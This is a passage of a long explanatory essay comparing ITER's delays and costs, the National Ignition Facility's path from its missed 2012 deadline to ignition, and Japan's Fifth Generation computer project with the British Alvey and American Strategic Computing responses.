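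ITER's members share the work of making components such as the divertor, which takes the exhaust heat from the plasma. Barabaschi says that Japan makes the divertor's outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and the bodies that hold them, and Russia makes the domes. The parts go to China, where a consortium assembles them into 54 units and ships these to France. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its role despite European sanctions over Ukraine.

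Governments wanted this arrangement so that their own industries would learn to build fusion reactors, and it has partly worked. ITER's strongest magnets use a superconductor called niobium-tin. The world used to make about 15 tonnes of it a year. Nine suppliers raised production to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years.

Dividing the manufacturing among members slows assembly. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, comes in nine wedge-shaped sectors. The members originally assigned seven to Europe and two to South Korea, whose share later rose to four. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* reports that each contractor had its own techniques and tolerances, and that both had to pay for mock-ups to prove their methods. A change to one part forced changes in others, and the "almost endless to-and-fro" had already cost ITER tens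 of millions of euros. A late sector also holds up the parts from other countries that fit around it. Europe completed its last sector only in the autumn of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

Contributions in kind make ITER hard to cancel, because every member has factories at home that would lose work if it left. The American fusion program of the 1980s depended on one government's budget and shrank when oil prices fell.

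### Schedules and costs

The table lists the dates and costs the project has announced. Some were not part of a formal baseline, which is an official plan of scope, schedule and cost.

| Announced | First operation | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Not set | About €5 billion |
| 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | About €5 billion |
| 2010–2011 | First plasma in 2019 | €13–15 billion |
| 2012 | First plasma in 2020 | No new total |
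| 2016 | First plasma in 2025, deuterium-tritium in 2035 | No total; €4.6 billion for the central organization |
| 2024 | Research operations in 2034, deuterium-tritium in 2039 | About €5 billion more; no total |

Nobody knows exactly what ITER will cost. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* explains that the €4.6 billion in the 2016 plan covered only the central organization, while the members' components made up more than 80 percent of the price. Members don't have to publish what they spend on those components, and labor costs and exchange rates differ. Physics Today extrapolated a 2010 total of roughly €13 billion from Europe's share, while Physics World gives about €15 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives a recent figure of €22 billion, taken from the trade service NucNet. In 2018 the US Department of Energy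 put the total at $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

The start of operation slipped nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but full current moved back by only about three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium fuel by four. The later milestones moved less because the new plan starts with a more complete machine. The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a short test with hydrogen at 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of full current, in a machine without its divertor. Barabaschi called it "rather symbolic". Workers would then have opened the machine again for further assembly.

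That is a fair defense of the 2024 plan, but it counts against the 2016 plan. Its managers aimed for first plasma as early as possible, and they got an earlier date by making that milestone a very small achievement.

### The 2014 review

The treaty requires an outside assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, who had run two American national laboratories, led the third assessment. His team warned in its executive summary that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

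The ITER Council, which represents the member governments, accepted the report on 13 February 2014. ITER (2014) announced only that the Council had unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. Science (2014) reported that the Council had also restricted the report to a few senior managers and council members, fearing that outsiders would see the project as a major failure. The summary leaked to the New Yorker, which published it.

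Madia's team made 11 recommendations, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. They included replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. The team also wanted a realistic schedule, a nuclear safety culture and less bureaucracy, as Fusion Power Associates reported. Bernard Bigot became director-general in March 2015 with a plan to carry out the reforms, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

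The review came out while American support was weakening. According to AIP, the estimated cost of the US contribution had grown from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in 2014, and its expected completion date had slipped from 2013 to 2032. GAO found that the Department of Energy could not set a baseline for its share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the project's US funding, tried to end American participation, but Congress kept the country in.

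### What caused the delays

Unsolved physics has delayed ITER less than the 1996 dispute might suggest. After 2006, physicists added hardware, notably coils inside the vessel to suppress the bursts of heat that H-mode plasmas release at their edge. The 2024 plan changed the armor that faces the plasma from beryllium to tungsten. Beryllium is toxic, erodes and traps tritium, while tungsten better withstands disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma that can melt the wall. But ITER's plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium, so the designers added more heating and a system that coats the wall with boron. Barabaschi says experiments and models have so far revealed no "show-stoppers". These changes came when the schedule was already slipping, and they didn't cause most of the delay.

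First-of-a-kind manufacturing did much more damage. Several vessel sectors had misshapen edges where they had to be welded together. Crews built up the edges with weld metal, then machined them with portable milling machines developed for the job. Inspectors also found leaks in a thermal shield, one of the cooled panels that keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. Chlorine compounds left over from manufacture had corroded the cooling pipes until they cracked. The cracks could not be removed, so ITER replaced all the pipes and shaved 2 millimeters off the panels around the welds to remove the contamination. Crews had lowered the first module into the pit in 2022 and lifted it out for repair in 2023. Assembly restarted in September 2024.

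In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator also temporarily stopped assembly over radiation shielding. The regulator had reason to be careful, because ITER will be radioactive after it burns tritium and nobody has licensed a machine like it. Under the new plan, the project will seek approval in stages, with a safety report at each one.

The pandemic closed factories and slowed shipping and inspections. But ITER says it had been clear since October 2020, only about seven months after Europe's first lockdowns, that the 2025 date was impossible. The target date had already slipped nine years, from 2016 to 2025, before the pandemic, the corroded pipes or the regulator's order.

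Governance and premature planning explain those first nine years better. In 2006 the members set a 2016 start date, but they did not finish the detailed design until 2010, when the cost tripled. Suppliers were already negotiating with seven governments' agencies over parts the designers were still changing. Poor coordination probably made the later manufacturing faults worse too, though ITER blames "quality issues" in design, manufacturing and project culture, and planning that was too optimistic.

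### The project in 2026

ITER has done much better since the reset. Manufacturers finished the last superconducting magnets in 2025, after about 17 years. Crews put the first two modules into the pit in April and June of that year. Each module contains a vessel sector, its thermal shield and two magnet coils. Assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021 and about seven in 2025.

Workers installed the fifth module in May 2026, according to NEI Magazine, and the sixth by the end of July, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). On 25 and 26 November, more than 100 people worked in shifts to lower the seventh between two modules already in place, with as little as 48 millimeters of clearance on each side. Voltgrid News reports that the last two should be in place by the spring or second quarter of 2027.

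Barabaschi told the Council's June meeting that a facility for testing magnets at their operating temperature had started work (ITER, 2026). The regulator has agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules for pressure equipment, and ITER expects the exemption to save time and money.

ITER tracks its progress with two ratios. The schedule index is the value of the work done divided by the value of the work planned, and the cost index is the value of the work done divided by its actual cost. ITER (2025) put both above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. Slides by Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, put the schedule index for 2024 at 0.99 and the cost index at 1.14, which means the work was almost exactly on schedule and cost about 12 percent less than planned. However, both indexes compare ITER with a schedule its managers wrote in 2024, after they knew about the defects. The members have agreed to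 the spending only through 2028, and their governments still had to approve even that when Barabaschi wrote in 2025.

The hardest assembly work is still ahead. Crews will weld the vessel's nine sectors together all at once, but the regulator must first approve files on the vessel and on radiation protection. Crews then have to install 440 shield blocks, the divertor and 18 kilometers of cable inside the vessel. The outer casing is due to be finished in 2033.

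### SPARC and stronger magnets

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which researchers from MIT founded in 2018, may make a burning plasma before ITER does. Its tokamak, SPARC, is under construction at Devens, Massachusetts, and is much smaller than ITER because its magnets are stronger. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises as the square of the field, *B*², and fusion power per cubic meter rises as the square of the pressure, so fusion power per cubic meter can rise as *B*⁴. The field at the center of SPARC's plasma will be 2.3 times ITER's, which by this scaling allows about 28 times the fusion power per cubic meter.

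| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of plasma ring | 6.2 meters | 1.85 meters |
| Field at plasma center | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | Up to 140 MW |
| Length of pulse | 400 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| *Q* target | At least 10 | Above 1 |
| Planned first operation | 2034 | 2027 |

SPARC's designers calculated in 2020 that it could reach a *Q* of about 11, using much the same confinement formula as ITER's. The company now talks mostly about passing 1, and *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives its reasons for expecting to do so. The schedule has slipped too. In 2021 CFS expected net energy in 2025. By May 2026 it planned to start operating SPARC in 2027, according to an article quoted in *The Future Always Happens Faster Than You Expect* (Brothers Judd Blog, 2026). In July its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC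 was about 80 percent complete but gave no new date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The $4 billion the company has raised must also pay for early work on ARC, its planned power plant in Virginia.

Other companies use similar magnets. In 2024, Energy Singularity, in Shanghai, ran a small tokamak with them and said it would finish a larger one, aimed at a *Q* of 10, in 2027. Tokamak Energy, in Britain, has been aiming for a pilot plant in the mid-2030s. Neither company has reported anything close to breakeven.

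These magnets use high-temperature superconductors, ceramics that carry large currents without resistance in magnetic fields too strong for niobium-tin to superconduct. Two physicists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich found the first of them in 1986, a year after the Geneva summit, in research not aimed at fusion. The material is brittle, and manufacturers took decades to turn it into long, flexible tape. The Japanese company Fujikura has worked on it for more than 30 years, according to Volny's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, and CFS has now ordered more than 10,000 kilometers of it.

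ITER's designers could not have used the tape in 2001 because nobody could make enough of it. By the time it was good enough, in the 2010s, the members had already produced most of their niobium-tin. Changing magnets would have meant redesigning the machine and renegotiating contracts on three continents. A large machine that takes decades to build has to commit to its technology early, and an international treaty makes that choice even harder to reverse.

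SPARC owes a lot to public research, including the tokamak data behind the confinement formula. It also descends from Alcator C-Mod, a high-field tokamak at MIT that had copper magnets and was funded by the Department of Energy. On its last day of operation, in September 2016, C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure (Graziano 2026, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*). The department had earlier cut C-Mod's funding to help pay for ITER, according to the New Yorker article excerpted in The Dish's *Bring The Light Of The Heavens To Earth* (2014).

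This is an argument against putting most of a country's fusion budget into one machine, but it does not make ITER redundant. A ten-second pulse in SPARC would not show whether a wall can withstand reactor conditions for long periods. Sibylle Günter, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany, told Physics World that she knew of no other project that would study the remaining problems as thoroughly in the foreseeable future. The United States could have had both C-Mod and ITER. C-Mod cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year to run, about 1 percent of the $3.9 billion the government expected to spend on ITER.

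## The National Ignition Facility

ITER is meant to hold a thin plasma with magnets for minutes at a time. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, instead uses lasers to crush a speck of fuel so hard that some of it fuses before it can fly apart. Livermore had until the end of September 2012 to get as much fusion energy out of a shot as the laser put in. It fell short by a factor of several hundred and did not succeed until 5 December 2022.

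### How lasers crush a capsule

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder smaller than a dime, called a hohlraum, and heat its inner wall until it gives off X-rays. Inside hangs a capsule the size of a peppercorn, lined with frozen deuterium and tritium. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer surface, and the escaping material pushes the rest inward, as exhaust pushes a rocket. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) says the capsule has to become about 40,000 times smaller. If that means volume, its diameter shrinks by a factor of about 34. The planners wanted the capsule's shell to move inward at 370 kilometers per second.

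Fusion starts in a hot spot at the center of the fuel. Helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the colder, denser fuel around the hot spot, which then fuses too. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, for about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

The planners defined ignition as releasing at least as much fusion energy as the laser delivers to the target, a gain of at least 1. They aimed for a gain of about 5 to 10, according to *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility*.

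### Why the planners were confident

American weapons designers had already ignited fusion fuel in nuclear tests, and a hydrogen bomb, like NIF, uses X-rays to compress its fuel, so the principle was known to work. The open question was whether a laser of NIF's size could do the same to a tiny capsule. Physicists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, had spent decades writing computer codes for this kind of problem and checking them against experiments on smaller lasers. *Report from the Integrated Modeling Panel* (Marinak and Lamb, 2012) says that the codes could usually calculate the temperature inside a hohlraum to within 10 percent.

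Construction of NIF began in 1997. *The National Ignition Facility*, a 2001 Livermore paper, projected experiments by 2004, but construction took until March 2009 and cost $3.5 billion. A separate program, the National Ignition Campaign, was meant to achieve ignition. Its cost rose from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion, and its end date slipped a year, to September 2012. Its scientists were so sure of their target design that they planned the first attempt with 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules of laser energy, although NIF could in principle deliver 1.8. In November 2010, two months after the first shot with a frozen fuel layer, Livermore presented plans for a laser fusion power plant called LIFE. The lab wanted a demonstration reactor running in the 2020s, according to Nuclear News (2013).

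JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, was more doubtful. It concluded in 2005 that ignition in 2010 was possible but unlikely, and repeated that judgment in 2009. It also asked for a standing committee of outside experts. GAO found that Livermore took four years to set one up and then had it report to the laboratory's own director.

### The 2012 deadline

The campaign fired 37 shots with frozen fuel layers. The best released about 2.5 kilojoules, roughly 1/700 of the laser's full energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) lists 84 of 86 milestones as complete. The other two were ignition and significant heating of the fuel by the helium from its own fusion reactions. The laser worked very well and exceeded 1.8 megajoules in July 2012. The milestone count makes the campaign look 98 percent successful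 because most milestones were for engineering.

People also described the gap to ignition in ways that sound contradictory. Some said the campaign had come about halfway, and others said a tenth of the way. Both figures come from the pressure in the hot spot, *P*, multiplied by the time it lasts, *τ*. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013), the best shots reached about half the *Pτ* that ignition needs. Livermore's own index was the cube of that ratio:

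index = (*Pτ* achieved / *Pτ* needed)³

Half cubed is an eighth, close to the 0.1 that Livermore reported. The energy released fell much further short because heating by the helium that fusion produces multiplies the output near ignition but adds little below it.

### What the models missed

The codes had predicted that the campaign's targets would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. When the yields came in low, modelers simulated the shots again using measured data. The new simulations still overpredicted the yield by a factor of 3 to 10, as Osolin reported in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (2015).

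That range makes the codes look better than they were, because by then the modelers were adjusting the laser power in their simulations until the timing of the implosion matched the experiment. The best yield was thousands of times lower than the planned gain of 5 to 10 required. But part of the error came from the feedback from helium heating. When Marinak and Lamb's panel compared the shots with simulations that left out this heating, the overprediction was only 2 to 5 times.

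Several things were wrong at once:

- The hot gas inside the hohlraum deflected laser light, and the X-rays pushed the capsule less efficiently than expected. The panel could not account for about 170 kilojoules, a tenth of the laser's energy.
- The X-rays were stronger on some sides than others, so the fuel ended up lopsided instead of round.
- A thin plastic film, the "tent", held the capsule in place, and it disturbed the implosion more than anyone had expected.
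- Bits of the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it.

Mixing happens because the boundary is unstable when a light material pushes on a dense one, just as water poured onto oil sinks through it in fingers. Small bumps on the capsule grow into spikes as it implodes. Crandall's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), which summarizes comments from ten outside reviewers, describes a "mix cliff", a sharp drop in yield once the shell moves faster than about 300 kilometers per second. The designers had expected to reach 370 before mixing mattered.

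The deadline made these faults harder to find. Marinak and Lamb say the pressure on the campaign led to complex experiments that tested many processes together, so each disappointing result had several possible explanations. They wanted experiments that isolated one process at a time, but a campaign with a few months left hardly had time for them.

In 2015 Livermore's modelers added the lopsided X-rays, the tent and the extra mixing to a three-dimensional simulation of a shot from March 2012. It predicted 1.5 times the measured yield. The best earlier two-dimensional simulation had predicted 15 times the measured yield, and the simplest, which treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, had predicted 125 times.

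### Ten years of smaller steps

In December 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, sent Congress a new plan. It set a three-year deadline for deciding whether NIF could ignite a target at all, according to Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012).

Livermore's physicists then tried an easier implosion. They made the early part of the laser pulse stronger, which smoothed out the bumps on the capsule but compressed the fuel less. By late 2014 this had raised the yield to about 27 kilojoules, half of it from heating by the helium that fusion produces, according to slides by Edwards (2014). These implosions also matched the simulations better. Another group switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones, and by 2018 the record yield was 54 kilojoules.

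These designs raised the pressure, but Livermore designer Kritcher said in a 2023 lecture that the hot spot still held too little energy. Designers responded with larger diamond capsules. On 8 August 2021 one released 1.3 megajoules, 25 times the 2018 record, according to Laser Focus World's *LLNL’s National Ignition Facility achieves 1.3 MJ fusion ignition* (2021). Two follow-up shots that winter gave only 0.7 and 0.43 megajoules. In August 2022 a Los Alamos paper on the low yields, *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022), still said ignition "has proven elusive".

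Four months later, a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy produced a gain above 1. The later figures in this table come from *Igniting the future*, a list by the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM.

| Shot | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the campaign, to 2012 | 1.5–1.8 MJ | 0.0025 MJ | under 0.002 |
| August 2021 | about 1.9 MJ | 1.3 MJ | about 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
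| July 2023 | 2.05 MJ | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

Some physicists date ignition to August 2021, when helium heating became the main source of heat in the hot spot and the burn began to spread. By the campaign's own definition, ignition came in December 2022. Livermore had achieved it ten times by October 2025, according to OKdiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. The April 2025 yield was still the record in November 2026.

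The yield grew about twentyfold in the six years after 2012, to only a few percent of the laser energy, and then 25-fold in the next three. In 2018 the program would have looked hopeless to anyone judging it by the ratio of energy out to energy in. The pressure and the degree of self-heating were better guides, but they could not be used to predict when ignition would come either.

### Laser light and electricity

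The gains in the table are fusion energy divided by the energy of the laser light. By that measure NIF has done much better than any tokamak, since JET's best *Q* was 0.67, but its laser is very inefficient. For the February 2024 shot, *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) puts the energy stored in the laser's capacitors at 330 megajoules, of which 2.2 reached the target. The fusion energy was 1.6 percent of that stored energy. The paper comes from Pacific Fusion, a company developing a rival method, but the arithmetic is simple. By the same calculation, the record shot would come to about 2.6 percent.

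With this laser, a target would need a gain of about 150 just to return the stored energy. A more efficient laser would need a lower gain, and *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024) gives a range of 30 to 100 for a power plant. According to the paper, NIF probably cannot reach that range. A plant would also have to fire perhaps 5 to 20 times a second, while NIF fired about once a day in its early years.

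### How the effort outlived its deadline

The work probably continued mainly because NIF also served the nuclear weapons program. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and has since relied on computer models and laboratory experiments to check that its weapons still work. NIF can expose materials to some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon even if the fuel doesn't ignite.

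Eight days after the deadline, Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) quoted Donald Cook, who ran NNSA's defense programs, as saying, "Ignition was never the endgame." The statement was convenient after a campaign named for ignition, but GAO had described the weapons mission as NIF's primary one in 2010, before the failure. Weapons scientists also wanted ignition, because only igniting shots could settle some questions about aging weapons. NNSA therefore had reason to keep NIF running without ignition while still trying to achieve it.

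Slides by Quintenz (2012), who ran the NNSA office responsible, list $110 million for ignition research in fiscal 2012 and a request for $84 million in fiscal 2013. Funding for facility operations and target production, which covered NIF and two other machines, stayed at about $265 million. Ignition's share of NIF's experiments was to fall from about 80 percent to less than half, with the rest going mostly to a backlog of weapons work.

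Livermore's other fusion projects did worse without a second sponsor. Its mirror machine never ran, and the schedule for the LIFE power plant collapsed with the ignition campaign. Officials could also point out that NIF's laser worked and that the pressure was within a factor of two or three of the goal, which must have helped NIF keep its funding. But a fusion energy program with the same results would have been much easier to cut.

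NNSA has since got some of what it paid for. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos ignited a target whose hohlraum had windows. The windows let X-rays out so that researchers can expose test materials to them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LANL, LLNL Achieve Fusion Ignition with Groundbreaking Approach* gives the yield as 2.4 megajoules. Livermore is refurbishing NIF to run into the 2040s.

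### Trusting a simulation outside its range

The campaign's codes for inertial confinement fusion (ICF), the laser method, had matched many experiments on earlier lasers. But NIF had about 100 times the energy of Nova, Livermore's previous large laser, and created temperatures and pressures that no laser had reached. The output contained no warning that the codes' physics was no longer reliable. Christopher Deeney of NNSA admitted to Physics Today that the campaign "was built on a schedule predicated on the ICF codes being a good guide."

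Deeney was not worried about the weapons themselves, because the weapons codes could be checked against many past nuclear tests. That is a reasonable answer, but the planners had mistakenly extended the same confidence to a small capsule in a gold cylinder, for which they had no comparable tests.

JASON had no better code than Livermore's, but its members gave less weight to predictions that nobody had tested at that scale. Later forecasts were also poor. In 2012, several of Crandall's reviewers were optimistic that NIF would ignite within a few years. The improved simulation of 2015 explained an old shot using defects that experimenters had found since, and NIF did not ignite until seven years later.

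Simulations became much more useful once they could be compared with igniting shots. Livermore's capsules contain a little tungsten to shield the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. Modelers found that the sharp edges of the tungsten layer encouraged mixing, so designers made the concentration rise and fall gradually. Two shots with the new capsules yielded up to 2.2 times as much energy as the closest comparable shot with the old design, according to the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). One released 8.6 megajoules.

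## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American reply

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, translate between languages and converse with people. It called them the fifth generation, after earlier computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Livermore's physicists had trusted a mostly correct theory of how to ignite a fuel capsule too far, but artificial intelligence had no agreed theory at all. MITI's planners picked one, that intelligence rests on logical inference, and organized the project around it.

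MITI wanted Japan's computer makers to stop following American and British designs. It also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan used other countries' research without contributing its own. Computers of the time also handled written Japanese badly. Roland and Shiman (2002) say in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the American response, that the wish for machine translation was a large part of the motive.

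### A program as a proof

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes out the steps for the computer to follow. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks. This example is in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, carl).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

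The first two lines are facts: Anna is Ben's parent, and Ben is Carl's. The third is a rule: X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. Suppose a user asks whose grandparent Anna is. The computer applies the rule with Anna as X. It looks for a child of Anna's and finds Ben, then looks for a child of Ben's and finds Carl, the answer. The same three lines also answer the question of who Carl's grandparent is.

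Each match with a fact or rule is one logical inference, so this question takes three. The planners measured their computers' speed in logical inferences per second.

Logic programming appealed to the planners because it seemed to join several separate fields. The same facts and rules could serve as both database and program. Engineers could build hardware that did one basic operation, inference, very quickly. A computer can often check several rules or conditions at once, which suits a machine with many processors. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credits Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's research director, with seeing logic programming as the link between parallel computers and programs that use knowledge.

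Getting from there to conversation required two much bigger assumptions, neither of which anyone had shown to be true. The first was that people could write down what they know as facts and rules, and the second was that a computer that reasoned over them fast enough would behave intelligently.

### A hundred engineers on loan

In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, and Japanese computer companies lent it engineers for about three years at a time. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports around 100 young engineers and a cost of ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million. Other accounts give nearly ¥57 billion but only about $320 million, because the yen roughly doubled against the dollar during the project. The Fifth Generation had the goal and deadline of a crash program, but by either figure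 its yearly cost was below 1 percent of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research and development.

The plan had three stages. Engineers would develop the basic methods on single processors in the first, from 1982 to 1984, build the parts of a parallel system in the second, and build a complete prototype in the third. The last stage took four years instead of three, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

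Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist visiting ICOT in 1982, invented a version of Prolog for programs with many parts running at once. ICOT based its language, KL1, on the same idea, but left out one of Prolog's most useful features to make parallel work manageable. When several rules might apply, Prolog tries one, and if it leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. KL1 picks one and never goes back. If Anna also had a childless daughter, Dora, a simple KL1 version of the program above might pick Dora, find no grandchild and fail, even though the facts imply that Anna has one. Programmers could write the missing search themselves, but logic programming was supposed to spare them that kind of work.

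### How fast the machines were

ICOT's engineers first built single-processor machines, then linked the same processors into a parallel prototype called *Multi-PSI*. By 1992 they had five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). Each tested a different design, and the largest, PIM/p, had up to 512 processors in clusters of eight, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*.

| | Processors | Inferences per second |
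|---|---|---|
| Typical workstation, early 1980s | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Planners' goal | about 1,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |
| PIM/m | 256 | 128 million at peak |
| PIM/p | 512 | about 250 million |

The figure for PIM/p comes from *What is PIM?*, written while the machines were still under construction. It gives each processor's speed as 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on a simple test, joining two lists, and the total seems to be that speed multiplied by 512. Real programs also spend time passing data between processors. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* puts the gain on practical problems at several dozen to several hundred times the speed of one processor.

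One outside evaluator's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* concludes that the project exceeded its original speed goal. It did exceed the lower end of that goal, at least on paper. But the evaluator also warned that an inference in 1992 might not be quite the same unit as in the original plan. A KL1 step does less than a Prolog step because it never has to store the information needed to backtrack.

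ICOT also delivered an operating system that spread work across processors, a theorem prover, a large database system that it tested on biological data, and a legal reasoning system. Its engineers had therefore finished most of the work that could be scheduled in advance.

### Translation and conversation

The project did not produce the intelligence it had promised. ICOT's overview, written as the work ended, lists natural language processing among the future applications of the technology. The legal reasoning system was one of the project's best demonstrations, but law is an unusually favorable subject because much of it is already written as rules.

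The project's main fault was in its theory. A logic program can only draw conclusions from the facts and rules people give it, and ordinary conversation relies on an enormous number of facts that nobody thinks to write down. Much of that knowledge is also inexact. A word can have several meanings, and people choose the likely one from context, which plain true-or-false rules handle badly. Faster inference helps with neither problem. Computers eventually learned to translate and converse through statistical methods and then neural networks, which pick up patterns from huge collections of text. MITI moved in that direction in the 1990s, with a project on neural networks that some called the Sixth Generation.

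Off-the-shelf workstations overtook ICOT's special-purpose machines. From the mid-1980s, ordinary microprocessors got roughly 50 percent faster every year, because their makers sold them in large numbers and could afford to keep redesigning them. At that rate, a special processor five times faster than existing ones would lose that advantage if it took four years to design and build. After April 1993, ICOT spent two years on a follow-on project to merge its technology into existing computers, and its engineers moved KL1 to ordinary Unix workstations. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared the original and Unix versions.

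Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol, blamed the way MITI ran the project. He wrote that its fixed length, set phases and hardware deadlines suited industrial development but seemed to leave no room to change direction. ICOT said it wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, to take account of the results. Both accounts can be true. The reviews could change the next machine, but the choice of logic programming doesn't seem to have been in question. The planners of the cancer virus program had used their decision points in much the same way.

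Funding one approach to an open problem is a good way to test that approach. ICOT had a decade, steady money and, by the end, computers about a thousand times faster than those available when it started. Without such an effort, supporters of logic programming could have gone on saying for years that they only needed faster machines. The test was imperfect because KL1 lacked some of Prolog's ability to search. MITI also couldn't learn from the test which other approach to fund.

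### Researchers as the product

According to Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, most foreign observers called the vision a success and the lack of competitive hardware the main failure. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought they were missing the project's effect on people. ICOT gave engineers from rival companies electronic mail, colleagues at universities and a reason to publish abroad, all unusual in Japanese companies in the early 1980s. It also produced an unusually high share of PhDs and several professors. Warren thought Japanese industry gained research experience when engineers returned to their companies.

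Some evaluators praised the technical work more highly. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt credited ICOT with showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software. Another evaluator ranked the work "on par with the best in the world". Warren, Tick and Bibel all worked on logic programming or automated reasoning, so they were well qualified to judge the engineering but unlikely to ask whether ICOT should have chosen another field.

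Tick's defense is more convincing, though he admitted that his only evidence was his own experience. He also weakened it by asking whether Japan needed a national project of this size to build such networks. He would have preferred a permanent computer science institute, which could train people without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

Parallel computers became standard in the 2000s, when chip makers could no longer make single processors much faster without overheating them. ICOT had worked out early how to program hundreds of processors on irregular problems. But the later machines were developed from mainstream chips and graphics processors, and almost none run logic programs.

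### Britain's Alvey program

The announcement of the Fifth Generation caused alarm abroad well before ICOT had built anything. A British delegation went to the project's opening conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and Japan invited Britain to take part. The British government instead started its own program, named after John Alvey, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. It ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, a little over half of it public money. Its managers paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, user interfaces and programs that apply expert knowledge, whereas MITI had concentrated on one kind of machine.

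Alvey improved contacts between British universities and industry, but it did not rescue the country's computer makers. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies that had built ICOT's machines, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. American companies formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Warren describes both it and Alvey as responses to the Japanese threat.

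### Strategic Computing

The largest reply came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion, two to three times the cost of the Fifth Generation, on Strategic Computing, a program to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman treat Japan as only one of the program's causes. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already thought chips, computer designs and AI were ready to advance together, and President Reagan was raising defense spending anyway. But the Japanese project alarmed Congress, and computer scientists could use it to get funding.

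Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, disagreed about how to run the program. Kahn drew it as a pyramid in which better chips would allow better computers, then better AI software, and finally machine intelligence. He wanted to follow the research wherever it led. Cooper had to persuade Congress and the armed services, so he wanted products by set dates. The published plan included both ideas. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's managers tried at least eight ways of running the program, and none lasted long.

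| Part of the program | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Robot vehicle for the Army | Canceled, though related research vehicles continued |
| Pilot's Associate | Software to assist Air Force pilots | Canceled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle management | Planning software for the Navy | Two systems in use by the late 1980s |
| General expert system | One reusable program for many kinds of expertise | Never achieved |
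| Speech recognition | Understanding spoken words | Met or exceeded its goals |
| Parallel computers | Much faster machines | Record speeds, but hard to program |

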